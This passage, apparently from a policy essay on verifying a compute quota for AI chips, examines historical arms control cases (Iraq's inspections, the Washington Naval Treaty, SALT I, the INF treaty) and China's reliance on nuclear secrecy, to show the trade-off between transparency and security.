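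Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone as well. Their forecast concerns military uses of AI, and inspectors would have to examine the software to tell these from civilian uses. A compute quota avoids much of that difficulty because it limits chips whatever they are used for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could have made limits on their armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. The economic cost would have been enormous. A compute quota would also restrict civilian uses to make checking easier, and inspectors would still have to enter buildings where chips do many kinds of work. The 29 cases offer no direct evidence on chips, since Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors.

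### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq's government faced this trade-off after the Gulf War of 1991, when the UN Security Council prohibited it from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council made the lifting of sanctions depend on cooperation with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and a new UN commission, UNSCOM. Iraq destroyed its stocks, but largely in secret, and got rid of the records. It then obstructed the inspectors for years. In 2003 the United States invaded to end weapons programmes that Iraq had already given up.

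In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the floor was high, because the United States had good reason to think that satellites and spies would miss a new weapons programme. Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon before the war without American intelligence realising it, and it still had the scientists. It also hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected in 1995.

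Iraq could tolerate only limited inspections because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. Inspectors had to search his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security organisation that guarded him had also concealed the weapons programmes. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam's officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to Saddam's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

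Some scholars doubt that any inspections could have proved that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, proved this at modest cost. But the group worked under a military occupation, after the regime had fallen. Its success shows that a thorough enough search could settle the question, but it doesn't show that Saddam could have survived such a search.

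A popular rival explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. The main evidence comes from his conversations with the FBI after his capture, which Battle collected and published in *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (2009). In June 2004 he said that Iran was the major factor in his refusal to let inspectors return, according to The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation, arguing that nothing corroborates it and ample evidence contradicts it. Saddam was also a prisoner choosing how to present himself, so his words are weaker evidence than recordings of private meetings held at the time.

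Even if Saddam was telling the truth, part of what he said supports the trade-off. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saddam’s Weapons Bluff Aimed at Iran* quotes his view that inspectors would have shown the Iranians "where to inflict maximum damage to Iraq". He feared what inspections would reveal to Iran, rather than to the United States.

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on the captured records, poses a more serious challenge. It finds no new evidence for the Iran explanation either, and argues that Saddam stopped cooperating mainly because he concluded that the United States would never lift the sanctions. As early as August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. For several years Iraq admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew, because it feared that new admissions would bring more punishment.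 When Kamil defected and could tell the inspectors the rest, Iraq handed over boxes of documents, which made Western governments more suspicious. In 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that sanctions should not end merely because Iraq had met its obligations on weapons.

According to the chapter, inspections did threaten the regime, but this mattered mainly in the later 1990s, especially after 1998. By the chapter's own account, its theory cannot explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in November 2002, when an American invasion loomed.

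The difference matters for treaty design. If the danger from inspections was the main obstacle to a deal with Iraq, less revealing inspections might have rescued it. But even harmless inspections would have failed if the United States was never going to reward compliance. The record is strong evidence that intrusive inspections can threaten a government's survival, and weaker evidence that this threat prevented the deal, because a deal also needed an American government willing to keep its side.

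### Inspectors who belong to neither side

In theory, a third party could remove this trade-off by carrying out the inspections. It would have full access to the inspected state but would tell the rival only whether that state was complying. The rival could then verify compliance without learning anything it could use in a war.

UNSCOM was supposed to be such a third party, and the CIA's presence in its teams shows how this remedy can fail. Coe and Vaynman also raise the opposite concern, that a biased inspector might find a violation and not report it. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, likewise say that every party must trust the third party both to detect violations and to keep secrets. These requirements can conflict, because inspecting weapons sites well takes experts who know how such weapons are made, and many of them come from the governments with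 the most interest in what the inspections find.

### Other explanations for the rarity of arms control

Nancy Gallagher and others see domestic politics as the greater obstacle, because opponents of an agreement can always demand more verification than it provides. Coe and Vaynman reply that this tactic works only because the trade-off between reassuring one side and endangering the other is usually severe. If inspections were harmless, the other side could accept as many as the opponents wanted, leaving them with no objection.

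The reply assumes that the hawks would be satisfied at some point. The Reagan officials who demanded inspections expecting a Soviet refusal would presumably have found another objection if Moscow had agreed. If Gallagher is right that sufficiency is a political judgment, the floor in Coe and Vaynman's model is partly political. Egel and Vaynman suggest that political judgment can also move the ceiling. In the mid-1980s Soviet leaders changed their minds about how much secrecy they needed, which helped make on-site inspections acceptable.

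Another explanation for states' reluctance to pursue arms control is that they want superiority. James Cameron argues that American beliefs about nuclear superiority affected US willingness to pursue arms control during the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman answer that a state that wants to be ahead should still want to do it as cheaply as possible, so it could offer its rival a deal that preserved its lead and spared both the expense of an arms race.

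For that to work, the weaker state has to accept an inferior position, and the stronger state has to compensate it enough to do so. This is easy in the model because the two states can divide the disputed goods in any proportion. Real governments may have nothing suitable to offer, or may be unable to defend the concession at home. A trailing state may also believe that it can catch up, and so value a permanent second place much less than the leading state thinks it should.

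## When have rivals accepted unequal limits, and how were they checked?

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit of 315,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the day), while the United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons. That 5:5:3 ratio lasted until the end of 1936 without any inspections. Over the same years, the great powers failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. In 1972 the United States accepted fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union, and in 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Three of these negotiations succeeded and one failed in good part because of differences in what each side could see without the other's help and what else inspectors would have learned.

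### The Washington Naval Treaty

Japan's navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. The navy minister, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted this because he expected Japan to do worse in an arms race. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, quote his view that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. President Harding had told a friendly journalist that if the other powers refused to deal, "then the United States is going to go to it". American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegates, so the Americans knew Japan would settle for 60%.

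Japan got something in return. The United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 415,000, by Arms Control Wonk's count (2012). Katō saw that this would make the American fleet less of a threat in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines but not Hawaii (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924). An American fleet fighting near Japan would therefore be thousands of miles from a first-class base, so the overall 5:3 ratio would be closer to equality in the waters that mattered most to Tokyo.

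No inspectors checked compliance. Each government had to tell the others when it authorised a new capital ship, when it laid the keel and how large the ship was. It had six months to disarm the ships it was giving up and eighteen to finish scrapping them. Otherwise, the powers relied on spies, attachés and newspapers.

In 1932 the British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns, as quoted by Coe and Vaynman. In 1921 it had expected to hear before long of any battleship that a rival was building. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty considered that unimportant.

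Officials in Washington also worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. The treaty barred the United States from strengthening those defences, so the Americans could not have fixed any weaknesses the inspectors found.

In 1930 the London Naval Treaty extended the limits to smaller warships, with a different ratio for each kind. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* lists tonnages that gave Japan 60% of the American allowance for heavy cruisers and 70% for light ones. Britain took fewer heavy cruisers than the United States and more light ones, because it had an empire to patrol. Negotiators who limit several things at once can give each state more of what it most needs, but a quota on total compute would leave them less room to do that.

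### Japan leaves the treaty and closes its shipyards

Japan eventually left the Washington treaty because it objected to the ratio. Its ambassador to the United States, Saito, gave notice in December 1934. He explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system". A Japanese statement in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past called the inferior ratio "detrimental to our national prestige". Japanese delegates walked out of the next naval conference on 15 January 1936, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the treaty expired that December.

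Better monitoring would probably not have kept Japan in the treaty. Maurer and Maurer argue that the treaty depended on Japan's fear of what American shipyards could build. Katō had accepted 60% for that reason, but during the Depression the United States seemed unwilling to pay for a large navy, so Japan's naval leaders concluded that American industrial potential would matter little.

While the treaty was in force, Japan relied on secrecy and the lack of verification to build some ships slightly larger than allowed, according to 19FortyFive. Its biggest secret was the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, which it began building in November 1937, after the treaty had expired. The treaty had allowed 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns.

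Foreign attachés soon knew that Japan was building very large battleships, but not how large. Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, reported to Washington that the British ambassador had heard in December 1936 that the Japanese navy was testing 18-inch guns. NavWeaps, a naval history site, traces the American estimates of the ships' size. In January 1938 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported two ships of "considerably greater tonnage than 35,000 tons", and most of his foreign colleagues guessed about 45,000. By October 1942, when the two countries were at war, the American estimate had fallen to 35,000. Analysts reached 60,000 only in February 1944, after a reconnaissance aircraft photographed one of the ships, and the design experts they consulted called a ship of that size impractical.

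If Japan had built two of these ships under the treaty and declared them at 35,000 tons each, it would have hidden at least 50,000 tons. Its real tonnage would have risen from 60% to almost 70% of the American total, the ratio its navy had wanted in 1922. The Admiralty was right that nobody could hide a battleship, but a rival could count every ship correctly and still badly misjudge their total tonnage.

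Japan also became harder for outsiders to observe over time. *Blinded by the Rising Sun* (Pyke, 2016), a thesis on American intelligence about Japan, describes the country as remarkably open in the 1920s. The navy ministry fully answered American letters about its air service and let attachés tour its air stations. When it wrote that the number of its reserve airmen was "difficult to express" in figures, the attaché asked for a meeting and learned that it had none. After Japan went to war in China in 1937, American observers could find out very little. A government that relies on unilateral monitoring may therefore depend on its rival's openness, which the rival can withdraw.

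Japan's secrecy was enough to loosen the naval limits that remained. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without Japan. It kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships but had an "escalator clause" that let the parties exceed it in some circumstances. In February 1938 all three asked Japan what it was building. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament that Japan had declined to say (Hansard, 1938). Hull, the American secretary of state, still wanted to invoke the clause. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull (1938) conceded that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, but argued that Japan's refusal to provide information affected American security.

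### Armies and air forces between the wars

Talks on land and air forces began in 1921 and had failed by the mid-1930s. The main inequality at issue came from the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned a German air force. France wanted Germany to remain militarily inferior.

Even with an accurate count of soldiers and warplanes, outsiders would have had trouble judging a country's strength on land or in the air, because so much of it was civilian until a war began. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and British officials noted that France could also draft skilled mechanics from every trade into its air force. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. The United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended.

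Inspectors could have learned more, and France insisted on having them. Allied officers had set a precedent by supervising German disarmament in the 1920s. But by the middle of that decade the German army had secretly arranged to train pilots in the Soviet Union, where the officers had no authority. Coe and Vaynman are therefore too generous when they say the supervision worked, a claim they base on the British and French governments' belief that it did.

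Britain refused inspections because they would reveal shortages in its own forces, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The Admiralty warned in 1932 that stocks of some war materials had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know.

Much of this worry concerned France, a friendly country. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend France against German attack. Inspections would have shown the French that Britain could do little to keep that promise, and British ministers feared this would weaken the system of alliances that kept the peace. So an inspection can harm a state by reducing its allies' confidence in it, even if its enemies learn nothing.

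Coe and Vaynman found little support in the conference records for another explanation of the pattern of interwar agreements, that states were willing to limit offensive weapons but not defensive ones. The delegates couldn't agree on which weapons were offensive, and each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

Germany's demand for equal rights is harder to dismiss. France wanted to keep Germany weaker, and Hitler withdrew Germany from the disarmament conference in October 1933. The two countries disagreed about the ratio itself, which even harmless inspections would not have settled.

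### From the 1964 freeze proposal to SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that the superpowers freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspectors on both sides' territory. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. A secret American paper from 1963 had concluded that Moscow's main worry about inspections was military, because inspectors might find targets for an attack on Soviet nuclear forces.

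American officials also had doubts, according to documents that Coe and Vaynman collected. Some inspections would have covered re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, and might have revealed details of American warheads and the devices that help them get past defences. The officials decided that inspecting the factories was not in the American interest, but that nobody could judge Soviet compliance without it.

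Eight years later the superpowers signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, which had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to satellites. By then American satellites could reliably count Soviet missile silos and submarines, though not the missiles themselves. The negotiators therefore limited launchers, meaning the silos and the launch tubes on submarines. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them.

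The agreement froze the launchers for five years at unequal levels. On land, the United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union had about 1,618, including those under construction. The Soviet figure was an American estimate, because the agreement did not give one. On submarines, the United States had 656 and the Soviet Union was credited with 740. The United States could increase its submarine launchers to 710 and the Soviet Union to 950, but only by dismantling older launchers. In total, the Soviet Union had 2,358 launchers to America's 1,710, a ratio of 1.4:1.

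The United States could accept this because launchers were only one measure of nuclear strength. It had begun to put several independently aimed warheads on a single missile, which the Soviet Union could not yet do. It had roughly twice as many warheads in total and about three times as many long-range bombers, which the agreement left out. It could also count on British and French nuclear weapons, and on American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory.

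Many in Congress still disliked the unequal numbers. When Congress approved the agreement, it adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson that asked for equality in any later treaty. The technical lead that made the ratio tolerable was temporary. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple warheads in 1973, and its larger missiles could eventually carry more of them.

The United States already had spy satellites when the 1964 freeze proposal failed. The first had returned photographs in 1960. By 1972 their coverage had improved and officials trusted them more, but the Soviet Union had also caught up in weapons. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 a freeze would leave it ahead in launchers. Moscow might well have rejected the 1964 terms even if both sides had been able to see everything.

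### The INF Treaty and its sensor

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both sides had the same limit of zero, but to reach it the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Satellites could not verify the ban because these missiles were smaller than the ones in silos and their launchers were vehicles that could move at night. American negotiators therefore proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of any site that might be connected to missiles. The Soviet Union refused, believing that the United States would use the inspections to learn the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons.

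Then officials in Washington considered that Soviet inspectors with the same rights might learn about stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial processes. In the internal debate, the idea became known as the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all.

By 1987 the two sides had partly swapped positions on inspections. The Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov pointed out that the Americans now wanted to station inspectors only at the gates of missile factories, while his government would let inspectors inside. Coe and Vaynman suspect that some of the Soviet offers were bluffs, but internal papers show that the Soviet government was seriously considering inspections.

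The Soviet military resisted this change of mind. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors visiting Soviet divisions in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning their weakness and disorganisation. The politicians overruled him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that the opposition to inspections had basically been "an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Britain had also wanted to hide weaknesses in 1932, but exposing those would have damaged an alliance. In the Soviet case, the officers responsible for the weaknesses had the most to lose, and inspections would even have helped Gorbachev supervise them.

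One factory was especially difficult to monitor because it had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and would go on making the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The missiles looked similar and left the factory in closed canisters. If American inspectors had opened every canister, they would have learned far more about the SS-25 than the Soviet Union would accept.

The solution was to measure only the second stage, because the two missiles had the same first stage but second stages of different dimensions. An X-ray scanner at the factory gate could do this through the canister and show which missile was inside, without revealing the rest of the design. In late 1983, the Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor factory gates, and Sandia built a full-scale site to test them.

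Even a device this limited caused arguments. American experts had to explain the technology to Soviet negotiators, and the two sides were still discussing how to use it after the treaty took effect. Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

The final treaty also allowed short-notice inspections and let inspectors confirm that missiles were destroyed. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. The risk was tolerable partly because both countries kept thousands of warheads on longer-range missiles, so a few hidden SS-20s would hardly have changed the balance. A quota that covered all of a state's AI chips would leave no such reserve, so hidden chips would matter more.

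### What the four cases support

Rivals accepted unequal terms when they could see serious cheating from outside, as with battleships and missile silos, or when they could design inspections that exposed little else, as with INF missiles. Nobody found a way to do either for armies and air forces.

The accepted inequalities were modest compared with the American lead in compute, which is about 10:1.

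| Agreement | Larger number | Smaller number | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1922 | United States, 525,000 tons | Japan, 315,000 tons | 1.7:1 |
| Capital ships, 1922 | United States, 525,000 tons | France and Italy, 175,000 tons each | 3:1 |
| Missile launchers, 1972 | Soviet Union, 2,358 | United States, 1,710 | 1.4:1 |
| Missiles destroyed, 1987 | Soviet Union, 1,846 | United States, 846 | 2.2:1 |

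Japan in 1922 and the United States in 1972 also had compensations that the ratio did not count, unfortified islands for Japan and extra warheads for the United States. These precedents show that a great power will sometimes accept a smaller share. They are weak evidence that China would accept a ratio anywhere near the present one, or would do so without a substantial concession elsewhere.

Four cases cannot establish a general rule about monitoring either. Coe and Vaynman selected them to test their own theory and knew how each had ended. They also judge how dangerous inspections were largely from what officials said at the time, and those officials had views about the deal. Gorbachev's advisers may have decided that inspections were harmless because they wanted a treaty. The ban on biological weapons, with its verification problems, also does not fit the pattern.

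Domestic politics could explain several outcomes. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* that governments mostly use arms control to endorse limits they have already chosen for internal reasons. That describes 1922 quite well. The British economy had shrunk by almost a tenth in the previous year, Japanese politicians wanted to spend less, and Senator William Borah was leading a campaign in Congress against a naval build-up.

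But Costlow's argument doesn't easily explain why governments that wanted to save money limited their battleships and not their armies or aircraft. Mostly the same governments made these choices in the same period, so this is the best evidence among the four cases that visibility mattered. It is not conclusive, because battleships were extremely expensive and limiting them also saved a lot of money.

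## How does secrecy protect China's nuclear forces?

None of the limits in the previous section applied to China. Its nuclear forces have relied instead on strategic opacity, which means deliberately keeping the size, quality or location of a state's capabilities secret for security. Chinese strategists have explained why they think the weaker side needs this secrecy. They were writing about missiles, so their argument may not apply to computing, but it is good evidence of how a Chinese government might regard foreign inspectors.

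### Deterring with a force that might not survive

Wu Riqiang, a former missile designer who now teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sets out the reasoning in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013). China had about 240 warheads at the time and the United States had several thousand. Wu lists four ways a state can be sure that some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. It can build a very large number of weapons, always keep a quiet submarine at sea, launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, or keep mobile missiles moving at random. China did none of these. Its submarines were noisy, and it stored most of its warheads away from its missiles, so it would have needed warning to get them ready.

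By the standards that American analysts applied to the Soviet Union, China therefore had no reliable means of retaliation. Wu argues that it could still deter an attack through first-strike uncertainty, an attacker's doubt that it could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before any were fired back. He treats this as a probability, from zero to 100%, that the attacker would suffer retaliation.

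A single surviving missile could destroy a city, so a disarming attack has to be almost perfect. Suppose a state has 25 missiles and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 7% chance of destroying them all. Even if it had a 99% chance against each missile, it would still run a risk of more than one in five that at least one survived. (The numbers are invented, and independence flatters the defender, since one well-placed spy could give away every site at once.)

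Keeping the total number of missiles secret also helps deter an attack, because an attacker that has found 25 can't be sure it has found them all. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of a 26th, it faces at least a 10% risk of retaliation, however reliably it can hit the other 25. Publishing the exact total would therefore help an attacker even if every location stayed secret.

Scholars disagree about how well secrecy protects China's nuclear forces. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that the United States could disarm China, but Wu thinks their argument assumes unreasonably good intelligence. Avery Goldstein has argued that uncertainty is enough to deter an attack. Wu finds this too optimistic because the uncertainty might be very small.

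### Hiding, moving and the Scud hunt

Concealment makes China's missiles harder to hit and makes an attacker less confident. In peacetime, China's missile force keeps its mobile missiles in underground facilities. In 1995, after more than a decade of work, China completed a network of underground missile sites known as the Great Wall Project. If Beijing expected an attack, crews would drive the missiles to hidden sites, and from there to launch sites if the order came. When crews learn that a foreign satellite is about to pass overhead, they stop and camouflage their vehicles.

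The Gulf War of 1991 is the usual evidence that hiding missiles works, but Wu warns in a footnote against applying it to China. The American-led coalition carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, and there is no evidence that it destroyed a single mobile launcher. American intelligence watches China's nuclear forces much more closely in peacetime than it watched Iraq's Scuds, so Wu expects it would do much better against China. Iraq had also dispersed its launchers, whereas a surprise attack on China might catch many missiles still in their garrisons.

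Mobile missiles have their own weaknesses. A launch unit for the DF-21, a medium-range missile, includes six service trucks, which make it easier to spot. Chinese crews could also fire missiles only from sites they had surveyed beforehand, so an enemy could in theory disable the force by destroying all of those sites, without finding any missiles. Chinese leaders therefore couldn't be certain that their weapons would survive an attack, but Wu argues that an attacker couldn't be certain of eliminating them either.

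### How uncertain is enough?

Wu estimates how much doubt it takes to deter an attack by looking for when governments began to believe that China could retaliate. He concludes that American and Soviet leaders believed it by the mid-1970s, when China had about 25 liquid-fueled DF-3 missiles, which needed a convoy of trucks and took four hours to prepare for launch. Wu calls this threshold surprisingly low.

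Chinese leaders took about ten years longer to be convinced, until the missile force learned to launch without outside technical help in the mid-1980s. Foreign intelligence agencies could see that China had deployed missiles but not whether the crews could fire them, so they assumed the crews could. Wu considers this good for stability, because each side overestimated the other and was more cautious as a result.

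Wu's history shows when foreign governments thought China could retaliate, but not that this belief prevented an attack. By the mid-1970s the United States was courting China as a partner against the Soviet Union and had little reason to attack it. Wu also did not try to quantify the threshold.

### Openness for the strong

The United States and the Soviet Union took nearly the opposite approach. Under the START I treaty of 1991, they exchanged the numbers and locations of their long-range weapons, including geographic coordinates and site diagrams. As in SALT I, they promised not to hide weapons from each other's satellites. Each had so many weapons that its rival could know every location and still be unable to destroy them all. Britain and France have small arsenals, but each keeps at least one quiet submarine on patrol, so they could publish numbers without helping an attacker.

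In a chapter on transparency for *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, edited by Li and Zhao (2016), Wu sorted possible Chinese disclosures by their effect on deterrence.

| What China might disclose | Effect on its deterrent, in Wu's judgment |
|---|---|
| Exact number of weapons, and where they are | Harmful, because a rival could plan a disarming strike |
| Exact range and accuracy of missiles | Harmful, because a rival could work out what they can hit |
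| Trajectories and guidance systems | Harmful, because a rival could design countermeasures |
| Rough size of the arsenal | Harmless, and perhaps useful |
| Names and flight tests of new missiles | Useful, because they advertise the ability to retaliate |

Chinese scholars argue more generally that openness helps strong states deter others by displaying their strength, but exposes the weaknesses of weak states. Peng Qingyuan, a member of China's legislature, argued at a conference of parliamentarians in 1993 that the countries with the largest and most sophisticated arsenals should therefore be the first to disclose them. Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng suspect that the United States gains most when a rival refuses its demands for transparency, because it can then discredit that rival and justify containing it.

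The core of this argument is sound, and it is an example of Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off. But the argument only justifies withholding facts that an attacker could use, not a rough total or a general explanation of why the arsenal is growing.

### Intentions instead of numbers

Chinese officials offer openness about their intentions instead. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper published that November, says transparency about intentions and policies has "the most practical significance" in present conditions. It calls for each state to adopt such measures voluntarily and in its own way. The main example is China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. In September 2024, China also told some countries in advance that it would launch an intercontinental missile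 into the Pacific, and it has an agreement with Russia to notify each other of launches.

The white paper did not say how many warheads China has. It mentioned improvements in early warning, rapid response and the ability to survive an attack, but *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (Arms Control Association, 2025) found that it explained little about the reasons for the build-up. Rust (2025) argued in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* that more openness would not necessarily have been a good sign, because if China gave up secrecy, it might also be moving away from a purely defensive posture.

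Western analysts usually answer that intentions can change much faster than forces, and that a government may lie about them. Inspectors can't check a promise, and the best physical evidence for China's is that it keeps very few warheads ready to fire. *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* (Rust, 2025) put the number deployed at 24, out of about 600. Outsiders have more reason to believe the promise because they know something about the weapons, so openness about intentions can't fully replace openness about capabilities.

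### When secrecy makes a rival build more

Wu welcomes a rival's overestimates because they discourage the rival from attacking. But they can also persuade it to build more weapons, as happened to the Soviet Union.

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told him the same day that this "Open Skies" plan amounted to spying. The plan would also have revealed that the Soviet Union had far fewer bombers able to reach the United States than Americans feared.

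After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, and American intelligence agencies thought he might have 500 intercontinental ones by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on this "missile gap". The United States was in fact well ahead, and in September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers.

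The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that it would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. If he was right, Soviet secrecy helped to create the American lead that the Soviet Union then spent years trying to overcome.

Soviet secrecy was only part of the cause of the American missile buildup. Khrushchev also bluffed about the size of his missile force, and the Kennedy administration settled on 1,000 Minutemen after it knew that the missile gap did not exist. Pressure from Congress and the air force mattered too.

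Something similar has happened with China on a smaller scale. A Georgetown University research team led by Phillip Karber estimated that China had 3,000 warheads, and the Russian analyst Viktor Yesin estimated 1,600 to 1,800. In his chapter for Li and Zhao, Wu concedes that China's secrecy helped make such estimates believable and gave some foreign scholars a reason to oppose cuts in their own countries' arsenals.

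Wu replies that the supply of nuclear material limits how many warheads China can build. According to the estimates he used in 2013, China had 1.8 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium and 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. At 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 of uranium per warhead, the plutonium would run out after 450 warheads and the uranium after 640. Wu assumed that China kept about half the material in reserve, which left enough for 200 to 300 warheads.

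That was a good answer to the claim of 3,000 warheads, but estimates of the arsenal have since passed the ceiling. In July 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, estimated that China had about 600 warheads, with more in production. At 4 kilograms each, those would need 2.4 tonnes of plutonium. Either the old estimate of the stock was too low, or China has since produced more, or its warheads use less than Wu assumed. Inspectors could settle this quickly, but it is much harder for outsiders working alone.

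*China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, gave a figure of 620 in June. The two estimates are close, but Hans Kristensen works on both, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

People disagree much more about the future. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and many in Washington see a sprint toward parity, according to *China’s Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang offers a less alarming explanation. He argues that since the 1960s China's leaders have sized their force according to who they thought the main adversary was, and that the present build-up continues that strategy against a new adversary. He may well be right, and the fear of a sprint may prove as mistaken as the missile gap was. But an American planner who can't find out where China means to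 stop will probably prepare for the higher number.

### What followed the end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The United States chose not to renew it because it did not want to be bound by limits that did not apply to China. It has since pressed China to negotiate, but China has refused. Choi reported in June that China might be deploying more of its warheads.

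Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, warned that if Washington deployed more warheads after the treaty expired, Moscow would probably do the same. He also noted that American strategists were already discussing extra warheads to aim at China's new missile silos. China regards its build-up as defensive, but it could lead the United States to deploy a larger force against it.

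It is hard to say how much of this is due to secrecy. American officials object mainly to the arsenal's growth, which they can roughly measure, and publishing an exact figure would not have reduced it. A credible statement of where the growth would end might have helped more.

Chinese scholars doubt that China would gain much from openness. In the chapter for Li and Zhao, Wu cites Chen Zhou, who expects Western governments to keep accusing China however much it reveals. He also cites Guo Rui, who found that Western media's recognition of Chinese transparency depends on how friendly their home countries are to China, not on how much China's transparency has improved. Wu adds that transparency can correct a misunderstanding but can't resolve a real conflict of interests.

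Guo's finding is about newspapers, though, and intelligence agencies have more reason to care about accuracy. In 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, American agencies sharply cut their estimate of Soviet missiles once they had good photographs.

### Better sensors

Concealment also becomes less useful as sensors improve. When Wu wrote in 2013, nobody could find China's silos on Google Earth. By 2025 he had cited commercial satellite pictures of three new silo fields containing 320 silos in total.

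Mobile missiles and submarines may be the next to lose the protection of secrecy. Niu (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security*, reports that leading Chinese scholars see American anti-submarine warfare, missile defence and satellites that track moving vehicles as a serious threat to China's ability to retaliate. These technologies reinforce one another, because the fewer missiles survive an attack, the fewer the defences have to stop. If five missiles survived and the defences had an 80% chance of stopping each one, they would have about a one-in-three chance of stopping all five.

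Wu wrote in 2013 that American and Soviet satellites had improved a great deal since the mid-1970s without giving either country confidence that it could disarm China. An attacker still has to find every weapon, and it can't confirm that it has done so just by using better satellites. This inference from the past is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a future sensor that finds almost everything. Wu was less sure about missile defence, and wrote that neither government knows how much uncertainty it takes to deter an attack once defences are in place.

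China has been building a force that depends less on hiding. Satellite photographs can't easily show whether a silo holds a missile, so an attacker would have to aim at all 320 silos. Aiming two warheads at each would take 640 warheads, more than 40% of the 1,550 that New START allowed each side to deploy. China's six missile submarines have also reportedly begun continuous patrols.

This protects China against better sensors at the price of a larger arsenal, which is what alarms Washington.

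### Does a safer force make openness cheaper?

If China is secretive because its nuclear forces are vulnerable, it should be able to reveal more as they become safer. Its secrecy might instead be a national habit, in which case extra warheads and submarines would do little to make China more open.

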